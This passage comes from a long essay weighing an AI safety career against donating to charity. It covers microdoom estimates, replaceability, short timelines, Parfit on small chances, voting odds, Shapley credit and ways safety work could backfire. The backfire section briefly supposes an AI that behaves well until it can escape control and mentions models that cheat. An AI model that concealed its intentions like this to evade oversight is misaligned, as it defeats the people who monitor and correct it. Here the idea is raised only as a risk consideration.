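| Newcomer's contribution | 1.7 years of work added to about 15,000 | One person added to 350 |
| Chance that nobody else would do the work | 30% | 100% |

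Hassan's newcomer contributes so little because he would have 3.6 years to work, most of them at a beginner's level of output. He would graduate in 2029 and expected that around 2033 there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

Hassan's first input, a 0.75% risk that he attributed to Samotsvety, was wrong. A member of the group told him that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The AGI forecast he dated to January 2026 did not exist, and the group's real one was three years older. Hassan had used the AI model Claude to find sources and couldn't remember where the 0.75% came from. In May he added a correction and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

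Changing the risk to 25% multiplies the result by 33, to about 1.3 microdooms. A doubling then reduces the risk by 1.25 percentage points, almost exactly Jurkovic's figure. Once Hassan's error is corrected, he and Jurkovic nearly agree about what the field can do, but they disagree about how much of the work one beginner would do before AGI arrives and whether someone else would have done it anyway.

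Multiplying the inputs that Hassan lists gives about half his published figure of 0.04 microdooms, so his calculator probably includes a step that the post doesn't explain. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it changes whether the career saves more lives than the donor. The career saves about 300 present lives at 0.04 microdooms, which is more than the donor saves, but about 150 at half that figure, which is slightly fewer.

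### What safety research achieves

Hassan was least certain about the effect of each doubling. He used 5%, the low end of a 5% to 10% range that he took from an EA Forum comment. A commenter discussing Taylor's table supposed the same range. Hassan found no empirical measurement of the effect.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* shows how much depends on this guess. In the central estimate, 2,500 researchers share a 50% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by five percentage points, or 10 microdooms each. In the low estimate, 10,000 researchers share a 1% chance of lowering it by one point, or a hundredth of a microdoom each. The low estimate is 1,000 times smaller, with a factor of 4 coming from the larger workforce and a factor of 250 from pessimism about what the field can achieve. Both results are averages, so the next person would add less.

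There is some indirect evidence, but it doesn't give a number. In the 2023 survey, 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority than it does now. Most of them also said that alignment, getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is harder than other problems in AI. 80,000 Hours describes a continuing dispute between experts who see promising approaches and people who think that only stopping AI development would work. If the second group is right, another technical researcher may contribute almost nothing, and the useful recruits are people who could help stop development.

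A measurable laboratory result wouldn't settle how much one more person changes the risk. If researchers halved how often current models deceive their users, estimating the effect on the probability of catastrophe would still require knowing whether the method works on far more capable systems, whether the companies building those systems would use it, and whether deception would otherwise have caused a catastrophe.

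### How good you are, and who would replace you

Before you enter a field, you may not know whether you would be among its best people. Taylor argues that you should then think of yourself as a random member of the field and use the mean contribution as your estimate, even though most people contribute less than the mean. A commenter replied that people usually know something about their prospects. Someone who has published research and can get into a leading doctoral programme can expect to contribute more than someone with neither advantage.

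How much this matters depends on how unequal contributions are. Hassan used data from Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers wrote 15% of the publications, or 0.3 times the overall average per person. The median researcher in that data produces about two thirds of the average. In Jurkovic's third model, the median person achieves about a ninth of the average. Publications are a poor measure of reduced risk, and a few papers may account for most of a field's influence, so contributions to reducing risk could well be more unequal than the Norwegian publication counts.

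How replaceable you are depends on whether the field is short of jobs or good applicants. If it is short of jobs, your contribution is the difference between your work and that of the runner-up, who would otherwise have been hired. Suppose you would avert 10 microdooms in a job and the runner-up would have averted 8. You add 2, or somewhat more if the runner-up does something useful elsewhere. If the job would otherwise have stayed empty, you add all 10.

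The first case seems closer to the truth for junior technical researchers. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations hire those who need little supervision, and more money doesn't immediately create more places. Many of the field's fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

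Despite such selective hiring, the person chosen may often be about as good as several who were turned down. Even the best methods of assessing applicants predict job performance only moderately well, and people reviewing thousands of applications can spend little time on each.

Other roles are harder to fill. Experienced research managers and heads of operations are scarce, and an organisation that can't find one may be unable to hire anyone else. Vacancies for generalists can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable. A person who can supervise others also creates places for juniors who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* similarly argues that an hour of fieldbuilding, which means training people and creating organisations for them to work in, can lead to many hours of research by others.

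The type of research also matters. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that highly theoretical work might never happen without the person who chooses to do it, whereas someone else is more likely to do the empirical work. A theorist would then have a higher *d* than an equally talented experimenter, if their work is equally useful.

The next table combines these factors for two imaginary people, a graduate and a specialist. It assumes that there are 2,000 workers and that each doubling of that number cuts the risk by 5%. The graduate produces 0.3 times as much as the average worker and has a 30% chance of doing work that nobody else would have done. The specialist produces three times the average and has a 70% chance.

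| Baseline risk | New graduate | Scarce specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.01 microdooms (100 present lives) | 0.3 microdooms (2,300 lives) |
| 3% | 0.1 microdooms (800 lives) | 2.3 microdooms (18,000 lives) |
| 25% | 0.8 microdooms (6,500 lives) | 19 microdooms (150,000 lives) |

Only the graduate who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% does worse than the donor. But most of these figures are well below Wiblin's 60 microdooms and the 50 that people often use in arguments about AI safety careers, including several in earlier sections. If a doubling removed 0.5% of the risk instead of 5%, every figure in the table would be ten times smaller, and the graduate who accepts 3% would also do worse than the donor.

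### Short timelines

All this assumes that you have time to get good at the job. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, described three possibilities in a May 2026 interview. AI systems that can do AI research might arrive within a couple of years and lead to AGI by about 2030. The same might happen more slowly, with those systems arriving in the early 2030s. Or current methods might stop producing progress, and the plateau could last for decades.

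Some people argue that you should plan for the shortest timeline, because the world would then be least prepared and each person who was ready could do the most. Todd counters that students may not graduate in time, and that someone with ten years' experience in government might be able to help ten or a hundred times as much as a new graduate.

On a rough calculation, if ten years of experience makes you ten times as effective, waiting is better than acting now as long as there is more than a 10% chance that people will still be able to influence AI's course in ten years. But if the field keeps growing by 21% a year, it will be nearly seven times as large by then. In a logarithmic model, each person's work would be worth about a seventh as much. Your work would then be only about 1.5 times as valuable as it is now, and waiting would be better only if the chance were above about 67%. With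 a hundredfold improvement in effectiveness, a chance of about 7% would be enough.

Todd recommends that most people plan for a timeline somewhat longer than the shortest one, while those who are already established, and have less to gain from further preparation, can concentrate on the next few years. He thinks people can move into the field within months by taking an introductory course, talking to people who work in it, applying widely and completing a project that demonstrates their skills, but he warns that many of the jobs are very competitive. People who get no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, or help from their current job by donating, explaining the risks or building political support for a pause.

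His advice also covers non-technical work. According to Todd, organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed often named operations as their biggest shortage, and he also sees great demand for people in communications and policy. He thinks money is still useful too. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, told him that it had about 30 excellent projects and enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. A high earner who doesn't join might therefore still reduce the risk by paying someone else to work on it, instead of saving the 160 lives through health charities.

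Short timelines also reduce what that donor achieves. If AI ends poverty within a decade, it would have saved some of the children the donor saved anyway. If it kills everyone, the children the donor saved gain only a few years. Hassan estimated that a donation keeps about 74% of its ordinary value after allowing for both possibilities. A donor who planned to give for forty years would lose much more if the world changed after ten.

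### When AI does the research

AI systems that do alignment research could raise or lower a new entrant's *d*. Todd said that once AI agents can do AI research, each company could run the equivalent of perhaps ten million researchers. Even a small share of that capacity would far exceed the present safety field. In Jurkovic's logarithmic model, if AI systems did the work of 50,000 safety researchers, one more human researcher would avert about 0.3 microdooms, compared with 9 in a field of 2,000.

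AI tools that make every human researcher faster wouldn't have this effect. If everyone's output rises tenfold, yours is still the same fraction of the total, and in a logarithmic model only that fraction matters. Your *d* rises if the tools help you more than they help your colleagues, and falls if they help you less.

The people MATS Research interviewed expect the gains to go mainly to experienced workers. Senior engineers can recognise and correct badly designed code from an AI system, while juniors often accept it and create problems that need fixing later. Employers expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people who can choose good problems, direct AI systems and judge the results. For someone who would need several years to develop that judgement, automation lowers *d* by making routine work cheap and by leaving less time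 to progress beyond it.

The case for a higher *d* is strongest for work that has to happen before the automated researchers arrive. Someone will have to check whether alignment research done by AI systems is sound, and the systems doing the research may be ones that people don't yet trust. A person who develops a reliable way to check it could improve everything those systems produce. The logarithmic model also fits this work worst, because it treats an hour of work before automation and an hour after it as interchangeable. A newcomer who relies on this argument needs a realistic plan for contributing within the next few years, which again favours people who already have relevant skills.

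### What would narrow the range

Replaceability is probably the easiest factor to study. MATS reports that about 80% of the people who completed its fellowship before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. To measure the fellowship's effect, researchers would also have to follow applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60% of those applicants entered the field anyway, the fellowship made the difference for only about one fellow in five. Selection depends partly on luck, so the two groups should be similar enough to compare.

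Researchers could also study past safety work by asking, for each method that AI companies now use, who developed it, how long someone else would have taken to develop it, and whether it made the systems safer. The answers could show whether doubling the number of researchers came close to doubling the useful results, though not how much the work lowered the probability of catastrophe. Getting a more accurate headcount would be even simpler, and could remove most of the uncertainty over whether the field has 1,100 people or a few thousand, a difference of about a factor of five.

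Disagreement about the baseline risk may last longer. When the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument discussed it as a team, their forecast rose from 0.3% to 1%, still less than a tenth of his later estimate. Forecasts about the next two or three years of AI progress could help more, because people can check them in time to act on the result.

One person can learn how well they fit the work faster than the field can learn about the other factors. If you accept the experts' risk of 3%, and have a one in ten chance of turning out to be like the specialist in the table and are otherwise like the graduate, your *d* is about 0.3 microdooms. More than two thirds of that comes from the chance that you are like the specialist. A donor who spent a year finding out would give up one of forty years' donations, or four lives, and could return to donating for the other thirty-nine if they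 were not like the specialist.

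## Whether many small contributions add up

Many people work on AI safety, so their contributions may add up even if each person changes the risk by only a few microdooms. In the discussion under Thornley's essay about God's coin, one reader argued that the charge of Pascal's mugging fails if many actions, each with a tiny effect, together change the risk a lot. The reader altered the story so that you can take a bajillion actions, each requiring a sacrifice and each with a one-in-a-bajillion chance of sending everyone to heaven. Taking them all makes it certain that everyone goes to heaven, and the gain far outweighs the total sacrifice. If you refuse each action because its chance is tiny, you refuse them all, and everyone could end up in hell.

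Jurkovic's logarithmic model gives a realistic estimate of the combined effect. If 10,000 people joined a field of 1,100, the risk would fall by about 4 percentage points, which is worth about 320 million present lives in expectation. The first person to join would lower the risk by about 16 microdooms, or 16 in a million, and the last by less than 2. If all 10,000 ignored any chance below Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 and became donors instead, they would save 160 lives each, or 1.6 million in total.

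This argument is for people who ignore small chances. Someone who gives every probability its full weight doesn't need it, because even the last person to join the field is expected to save about 12,500 people alive today.

### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

The idea goes back to the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1981) responded to two essays which claimed that people who try to do the most good should ignore tiny chances. He argued that such people would then have no reason to vote, support revolutionary movements or contribute to many other public goods.

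Parfit (1984) expanded on this in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. One mistake is to ignore very small chances when they could affect very many people or when people take them very many times. For example, nuclear engineers might ignore any chance of one in a million. But if a country has 100 reactors, each with 1,000 components that each have that chance of failing disastrously on any day, it will probably have a disaster within ten days.

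Reactor parts fail separately, whereas people in AI safety are trying to prevent the same catastrophe. Another of Parfit's cases is closer to their situation. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a thousand altruists have a pint of water each. If the altruists pour their pints into a cart, the men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. But if every altruist kept his pint for that reason, the men would get nothing.

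Parfit thought ignoring very small chances was even harder to justify than ignoring benefits too small to notice. A very small chance is still a chance, whereas you can at least argue that a benefit nobody notices is no benefit.

Parfit also thought it was a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot alone changes whether he dies. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, and that you can have a duty to act because you and others together benefit people. On that view, you could join AI safety because of what all 10,000 newcomers achieve together.

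Parfit withdrew this answer four years later in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft. He wrote that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to what groups do together. An altruist should pour in his pint because his pint gives each of a thousand men a thousandth of a pint. Crediting people with an equal share of the group's result works only if the average contribution is the same as the marginal one. Where the two differ, Parfit says to use the marginal one.

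In the logarithmic model, the 10,000 newcomers avert an average of 4 microdooms each, but the last one averts about 1.6. Parfit still thought that picturing the group could help people take their own small effects seriously.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Voting is the best-studied case of many people trying to influence one result. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election, using state polls from the week before. They multiplied the probability that a voter's state would be necessary for a national win by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and the national average was 1 in 60 million.

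The Star Tribune's *Statistically speaking, does it make sense for you to vote?* gives an example in which the better candidate would improve life for 300 million people by the equivalent of $100 each, or $30 billion in total. A 1 in 10 million chance of bringing that about is worth $3,000, and a 1 in 60 million chance is worth $500. Most people would give up an hour to do that much good for others.

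Voting can be as worthwhile in a large electorate as in a small one. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) quotes a short proof by Toby Ord. It applies to elections without an electoral college and assumes that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. Suppose there are a million voters and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, spread over about 500,000 possible vote totals. With a single peak, a near-tie must be at least as likely as the average of those totals, so your chance of deciding the election is at least about one in 5 million. With ten times as many voters, the chance would be a tenth as large, but the result would also affect about ten times as many people.

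The first newcomer's 16 microdooms are 160 times a voter's chance of deciding the 2008 election in the best states. But people disagree about whether voting is a fair comparison. In one forum discussion, someone objected that democracy works properly only if most people vote, so every voter helps to maintain it even without changing the result. Another pointed out that vote totals influence which policies politicians pursue. A person who ignores small chances could vote for either reason. To choose AI safety on similar grounds, they would need to find side benefits worth more than the donor's 160 lives.

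Voting and a career in AI safety also differ in how much time they take. If voting takes an hour, the swing-state voter gets a 1 in 10 million chance for that hour. An 80,000-hour career worth 16 microdooms gives only about a 1 in 5 billion chance per hour. Higher stakes would have to make up for the career's lower odds, which come from a model that nobody can check against polls or past results.

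### When everybody ignores a small chance

Kosonen turns the voting problem into an objection to probability discounting. She imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth and many defence systems that each have a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent one in 20,000 chance. If they all fire, the probability that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But firing has a small downside, and crews that use Buffon's threshold treat their own chance of success as zero, so none of them fires and the asteroid hits.

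To avoid this, people who discount small probabilities have to consider what everyone can achieve together, but then they have to do the same for AI safety. Kosonen estimates that spending a billion dollars would lower the risk by at least one in 100,000, assuming the risk is only 0.1% and the spending removes 1% of it. That is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. If the risk is 5%, the same spending lowers it by one in 2,000, which is above both. She concludes that discounting doesn't undermine longtermism either way. If people should count their joint chance, preventing extinction still matters, and if they shouldn't, discounting is implausible because it leads to disasters like the asteroid.

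You can count the joint chance and still refuse to pay Pascal's mugger. More defence systems make it more likely that one will hit the asteroid. But if a googolplex of people pay the same mugger, the chance that any of them gets the promised happiness is still only the chance that he has magic powers.

AI safety resembles both cases. Researchers can try different approaches, but every approach will fail if no method can control a system much more intelligent than people. If there is a 30% chance that some method can work, technical researchers can't have more than a 30% chance of success, however many join. That is still far above any of the thresholds. If the chance were one in a trillion, working on the problem would be as Pascalian for 10,000 people together as for one.

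It is also hard to say who belongs in the group. In the logarithmic model, seven people joining a field of 1,100 lower the risk by slightly more than Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000. By that standard, seven friends who decide together would have a strong reason to join, but seven strangers who decide separately would each have none.

Kosonen asks whether young children, animals or intelligent aliens should count as members of the group. In another of her examples, many planets each face an incoming asteroid and have one defence system with a tiny chance of success. If the people on each planet ignore the other planets, they dismiss their own chance as too small, so nobody fires and every planet is lost. Some would probably have survived if all had fired. But if people count everyone in the universe, they may never be able to ignore a small chance.

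The same problem arises for people who are cautious about their own individual impact. With squared weights, the first newcomer's 16 microdooms count for only about two lives, so all 10,000 prefer to be donors and save 1.6 million people in total. If they applied the same caution to their impact as a group, they would value a 4% chance of saving eight billion people at about 13 million lives and would all join. They would still have a 96% chance of changing nothing, whereas Rio and Renzo could have been certain of saving more people.

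Hiller, in *Individual Climate Risks at the Bounds of Rationality*, argues that it is appropriate for individuals to ignore many small risks even when the collective effects are large, and considers activities such as driving a car, which may contribute to climate harms. However, Lewis, Srna and colleagues (2024), in *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems*, report results suggesting that people underestimate their individual impact on collective problems. Feeling that your own contribution is negligible is therefore poor evidence that it is.

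### You control only your own decision

The reader who answered Thornley admitted that humanity assigning one more person's worth of resources to AI safety differs from one person deciding to join. You can't make the other 9,999 people join. Your own decision averts about 1.6 microdooms if they all join anyway and you come last, or about 16 if none of them do and you come first, and both are far less than 4 percentage points of risk.

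A commenter on the forum *Summary* of Kosonen's paper asked why anyone who cares about outcomes should consider the group's probability. You can choose only between the options you have, and the group's probability depends on other people's choices.

Kosonen discusses two theories that might connect your choice to other people's. One is rule consequentialism, under which you should follow the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them. Working to prevent extinction might be one of those rules. The commenter replied that nobody can choose which rules everyone else follows.

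The other is evidential decision theory, which tells you to choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If you join, that may be evidence that people who think like you will join too. Suppose deciding to join makes you expect ten more newcomers. You would then expect about 170 fewer microdooms if you join, which is above Buffon's threshold, although you would cause only your own part of that reduction. The commenter found this kind of theory plausible but doubted that it makes enough difference, unless there are similar decision-makers across a vast or infinite multiverse.

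Kosonen also describes the philosopher Julia Nefsky's proposal that you can help bring about a result even if it doesn't depend on you. For example, your vote helps a candidate who still needs more votes and may not get enough. In the same way, a safety researcher might be helping to prevent a catastrophe that other people would have prevented anyway. That is a reason to take part, but it doesn't give you a number to compare with 160 lives.

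Anyone who decides for the whole group can count the group's whole effect. If a government creates 10,000 research posts that would not otherwise exist, it lowers the risk by the full 4 points. An individual who joins and persuades six others who would have stayed out accounts for more than one ten-thousandth of the group's effect.

### Thresholds and all-or-nothing outcomes

Adding up contributions also assumes that each of them does something. Budolfson and Spears analyse the good done by a donation to charity as a product of three factors:

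- how much more good the charity does when it increases its activity
- how much more active it becomes when its budget grows
- how much its budget grows when you donate

If any of these factors is zero, so is the product, and they warn that the last may be a "hidden zero". An excellent charity could have the same budget whether or not you gave. The equivalent for a career is being fully replaceable.

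Contributions can also be wasted when there are too few of them. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue that effective altruists often wrongly assume that a project's benefits vary continuously with its scale.

Suppose that a system for checking whether countries obey an AI treaty would lower the risk by one percentage point, but only if at least 1,000 people work on it. What you add then depends on what you know about the others:

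| Others working on it | What you should expect to add |
|---|---|
| 600 for certain | Nothing |
| 999 for certain | 10,000 microdooms |
| Any number from 500 to 1,499, all equally likely | 10 microdooms |
| 1,400 for certain | Nothing |

In the third row, you have a one in 1,000 chance of being the person who completes the team, so your expected contribution is the same as if each of the 1,000 had done a thousandth of the job. A threshold doesn't make your contribution worthless if you don't know how close the others are to it. But someone with good reason to think the project will stay far too small should work on something else. The same is true, as Parfit saw, if the project already has more people than it can use.

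Preventing extinction may seem to have the worst possible threshold, since humanity either survives or doesn't. In an older forum discussion, one sceptic argued that climate change is different because people can reduce it bit by bit, so everyone who works on it can make a small difference. Work on preventing extinction makes a difference only if humanity survives and would have died out without it.

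Someone replied that elections are also all or nothing. Another person gave the example of buying less chicken. Meat companies probably change production in large steps, so most shoppers who give up chicken change nothing, but a few trigger a large cut. On average, each shopper still reduces the number of chickens killed.

In the clearest example, the asteroid either hits or misses, but each system that fires raises the chance of stopping it. The first system raises that chance by 50 in a million, and the last, if all the others fire, raises it by about a third of one in a million. The chance of survival can therefore rise smoothly even though the outcome is all or nothing.

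The sceptic is right that someone who cuts their emissions may do a little good with near certainty, while someone working to prevent extinction has only a small chance of doing an enormous amount. This difference matters if you ignore small chances or want to be sure of having helped.

### Who gets the credit

People sometimes suggest that safety workers should measure their impact with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit within a group. A person's Shapley value is the average amount they add when they join the group, taken over every possible order in which its members could join one at a time. The usual alternative is counterfactual credit, which is how much worse the result would have been without that person, given what everyone else did.

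Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla take part in a rescue that saves 90 people. They can arrive in six orders. If any two of them are enough, Carla completes the team when she arrives second, which happens in two of the six orders, so her Shapley value is a third of 90, or 30. If the rescue needs all three, she completes the team when she arrives last, which also happens in two orders, so her Shapley value is again 30.

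| | Any two are enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Saved with Carla | 90 | 90 |
| Saved without Carla | 90 | 0 |
| Carla's counterfactual credit | 0 | 90 |
| Carla's Shapley value | 30 | 30 |

If Carla makes her decisions by Shapley value, she can go wrong in both cases. Suppose that Ana and Ben are certain to take part. In the first case, Carla could save 20 other people by herself. She joins the rescue because her Shapley value of 30 is more than 20, and those 20 people die even though the rescue didn't need her. In the second case, she could save 50 other people by herself. She leaves to save them because 50 is more than 30, and 90 people die. Parfit used similar rescues, with miners trapped in a flooding shaft, to reject the view that each person does an equal share of the good.

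Counterfactual credit gives Carla the right answer both times, but the three rescuers' credits add up to 0 in the first case and 270 in the second, not to the number of lives saved. Shapley values always add up to 90, which makes them useful to a foundation that wants to divide a prize.

Neither method of assigning credit changes how many people Carla should expect to save by joining. Suppose any two rescuers are enough to save the 90 people, and Ana and Ben each have an independent 50% chance of turning up. Carla makes the difference if exactly one of them comes, which has a 50% chance, so she can expect to save 45 people by joining. Afterwards she will get counterfactual credit for saving either 0 or 90. If the three agree to share the credit differently, she should still expect to save 45.

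The same is true of the 10,000 newcomers. If they are interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of 4 microdooms, but someone who joins after the other 9,999 have committed should still expect to avert only 1.6.

### What would settle it

Evidence could show whether safety work as a whole changes the risk enough for the argument to apply. Under the pessimistic estimate in the previous section, 10,000 researchers together have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point. Their combined expected effect is one in 10,000, which is exactly Buffon's threshold. If the true effect is any smaller, a person who uses that threshold can ignore even everyone's combined work.

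It would also help to know how your decision affects other people's decisions. If people who join tend to draw in others, the difference you make by joining includes part of what those others do.

Evidence can't settle which people someone who discounts small probabilities should count as one group. They need a rule that requires the crews to fire at the asteroid without requiring everyone to pursue every long shot, and Kosonen leaves its details open. Until someone supplies such a rule, a person who turns down AI safety because their own chance of making a difference is below a threshold should be able to explain why the crews should still fire.

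## Whether one more person could do harm

Nearly a century after Pascal, the French philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed the wager by saying, "An imam could say just the same." The New Republic quotes him in a review of a book about AI. His point was that Pascal's reasoning recommends Islam as strongly as Catholicism, which is an early form of the many-gods objection.

Some defenders of Pascal answer that you should still pick a religion and hope, because picking none gives you no chance of the reward. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one of the gods might punish people who wager for him and reward those who don't. If you have no reason to think that god is less likely than Pascal's, wagering is as likely to damn you as to save you.

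A career in AI safety has a similar problem. Your small chance of preventing a catastrophe may be no larger than your chance of causing one, perhaps by helping a company build dangerous systems sooner or by persuading it that they are safe. Most estimates in earlier sections leave out this risk.

### Subtracting the harm

Let *a* be the probability that your joining prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and *c* the probability that it causes one that would otherwise not have happened. Your personal difference is then:

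> *d* = *a* − *c*

Suppose your career has a 10 in a million chance of either preventing the catastrophe or causing it. If the whole chance were of preventing it, you would avert 10 microdooms. If 70% of the chance is of preventing it, *a* is 7 in a million and *c* is 3 in a million, so you avert 4 microdooms, which saves 32,000 present lives in expectation. At 50% the expected effect is zero, and at 40% your career causes 16,000 deaths in expectation.

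To match the donor's 160 lives, *d* has to be a fiftieth of a microdoom. The more influence you have, the smaller the share of your effects that needs to be good:

| Chance that you change the outcome | Share of effects that must help to match the donor |
|---|---|
| 10 in a million | 50.1% |
| 1 in a million | 51% |
| 1 in 10 million | 60% |
| 1 in 50 million | 100% |

An influential person therefore needs only slightly better than even odds of helping for the work to be worthwhile by expected value. But nobody can tell 51% from 49% in a matter like this, and at 49% the person in the first row would cause an expected loss of 1,600 lives.

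Good and bad effects can also differ in size. Work with a 90% chance of averting one microdoom and a 10% chance of adding ten usually helps, but it raises the risk slightly on average.

Rethink Priorities allows for harm in its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a program that simulates the results of charitable projects many thousands of times. A commenter on Hazem Hassan's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026) reported the model's default figures for a small project on AI misalignment. The project has a 96.4% chance of making no difference. If it does make a difference, the effect has a 70% chance of being good, and a bad effect would raise the risk 30% as much as a good one would lower it.

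On those figures, the project keeps 61% of the value it would have if it could only help. If bad effects were as large as good ones, it would keep 40%, and if they were about 2.3 times as large, it would keep nothing. The figures are placeholders. The model's developers hoped to supply well-supported defaults but couldn't agree on any, and told users to put very little trust in the figures they chose instead.

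The developers also found that 150,000 simulations were too few to tell whether a project on existential risk does good on average. The average changed sign between runs because a few very rare outcomes determined it, and it stabilized only after billions of simulations. They warn that the model treats its inputs as independent. If projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest through space, the average could be hugely negative, even if most effects were good.

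### What caution does to a mixed bet

In a separate report, Rethink Priorities compares imaginary projects that each spend $100 million on existential risk. Two of them differ only in how likely an effect is to be good. The one with a 90% chance averts about 160 microdooms per billion dollars, and the one with a 55% chance averts about 80. The second project still has half the expected value of the first, even though its effects are nearly as likely to hurt as to help. This is partly because the report assumes that bad effects are usually smaller than good ones.

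But if you are even slightly cautious about the difference you make yourself, all the projects at 55% are worse than doing nothing, while those at 90% are still worthwhile if you are slightly to moderately cautious.

The career in the example has a 7 in a million chance of helping and a 3 in a million chance of harming, and the case for it is just as fragile. With squared weights, it is about 48,000 lives worse than doing nothing. Even someone much less cautious, who would give up saving ten people only for a 1.4% chance of saving 1,000 instead of the 1% that expected value requires, should already refuse it. By contrast, someone who is cautious about how the world turns out should still favor a career that averts 4 microdooms.

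### Two warnings from April 2026

In a comment on Hassan's estimate, Yudkowsky wrote that anything you do about AI will outweigh the rest of your life's effects, and that the hard part is "having the sign end up positive". He thinks even being neutral is difficult, because worthless research still takes up other people's attention, and researchers who exaggerate their progress feed a demand for good news.

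He gave no figures, but Rethink Priorities' default values indicate how much the first point could matter. Under these, a project is about 27 times as likely to have no effect as to have one. If each project that seems to do nothing actually did about 1/44 as much harm as a successful project does good, the expected benefit would disappear.

Michael Dickens, who did contract work on Rethink Priorities' model, said the biggest omission from Hassan's estimate was the possibility of harm, and told Hassan so. Dickens believes much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell, and that researchers would have done better to concentrate on theory with no direct commercial use. He also worries, with less confidence, that work on today's models crowds out work on the far more powerful systems to come.

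Hassan admitted he hadn't thought of this. He suggested a 90% chance that each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. This would reduce the expected benefit by only a fifth. Dickens was not sure this was the right model.

### How safety work could backfire

The commercial argument starts with a robot cleaner that won't sell because it occasionally kills a baby. Research that prevents these deaths makes the robot both safer and sellable. If fixing visible failures also reduces every other danger, this is progress. But a more powerful system might behave well until it can escape control. In that case, fixing the visible failures would remove the warning signs while raising money for the next system.

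A company might release a system only if it puts the chance of catastrophe below 5%. Without your research, it estimates 8% and waits, but with your research it correctly estimates 4% and goes ahead. You have halved the danger of the system, but you have also exposed everyone to a 4% risk they weren't facing before. If the company would have released the system at 8% anyway, the same research halves the risk people face. So whether your research helps or harms depends on what the company would have done without it, which you may have no way of knowing.

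Some safety research has had commercial uses. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. This is good evidence that safety work can help to sell AI, but weak evidence of net harm. Being replaceable reduces the harm a researcher does as well as the good, and companies had strong reasons to invent something similar themselves, so the research may have brought ChatGPT forward by very little.

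A second charge is that worrying about AI helped to create the companies now building it. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, has suggested that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern was to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up progress. The grantmaker Alexander Berger repeated this in an interview. He didn't claim that Nielsen was right, or that the result was clearly bad, but he thought effective altruists had not grappled with it enough. The founders' interest in the risks is documented. We can only guess how much later today's systems would have arrived without them, and the answer would matter more for judging the decision to publicize the danger ten or fifteen years ago than for deciding whether to take a research job now.

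Berger also gave a more general reason to worry about raising the alarm. Suppose one in every 1,000 people who start thinking about the far future decides to end it, and ending it is 1,000 times easier than protecting it. Then the 999 who want to help are slightly outweighed by the one who doesn't.

Harm from false reassurance is harder to trace. Researchers have reasons to speak well of their field, their colleagues and their employers, so officials may hear that the problem is closer to a solution than it is. Safety work could also prevent small accidents that would have frightened people into better precautions. Bostrom has raised this possibility about catastrophes in general and said the direction of the effect wasn't obvious. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the case for them consists mainly of reasoning about incentives. Measuring the effect would require knowing which decisions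 would have been more cautious without the reassurance.

Writing about dangerous AI might make AI more dangerous. Language models are first trained on huge amounts of text, including science fiction about hostile machines and technical papers about systems that cheat. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that such discussion can be self-fulfilling, and cites work suggesting that models tend to return to habits from this first stage even after further training. Even if that is right, one more person's papers are a tiny fraction of the text, and developers can choose what to train on.

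People who agree about the danger also disagree about whether to join AI companies, as Tsimerman at first planned to do. Staff can study a company's newest systems and argue against releasing them. They may also help the company build faster and make it look more responsible than it is. If the company would otherwise have hired an equally good engineer who cared less about safety, a new employee adds caution without adding much speed. An exceptionally talented engineer is harder to replace and adds more of both, and so could do more good or more harm. Both sides argue largely from individual cases.

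One possible harm would not show up in *d*. An AI that had learned human values almost correctly might create a future worse than extinction, whereas one that had learned none of them would kill everyone. Research that got AI from learning none of these values to learning them almost correctly could therefore do harm without changing the probability of catastrophe.

### Cluelessness

All this assumes that you can at least guess whether *a* is larger than *c*, which some philosophers doubt. Cluelessness is the claim that we can't say, even in expectation, whether the long-run effects of an act are good or bad. Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen have written about what cluelessness means for people who give to charity. A bednet that saves a child also affects who is born, what they do and how societies develop, and those effects may matter far more than the life it saves.

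DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces his version of the argument to three premises. Applied to the choice between joining AI safety and donating, they say:

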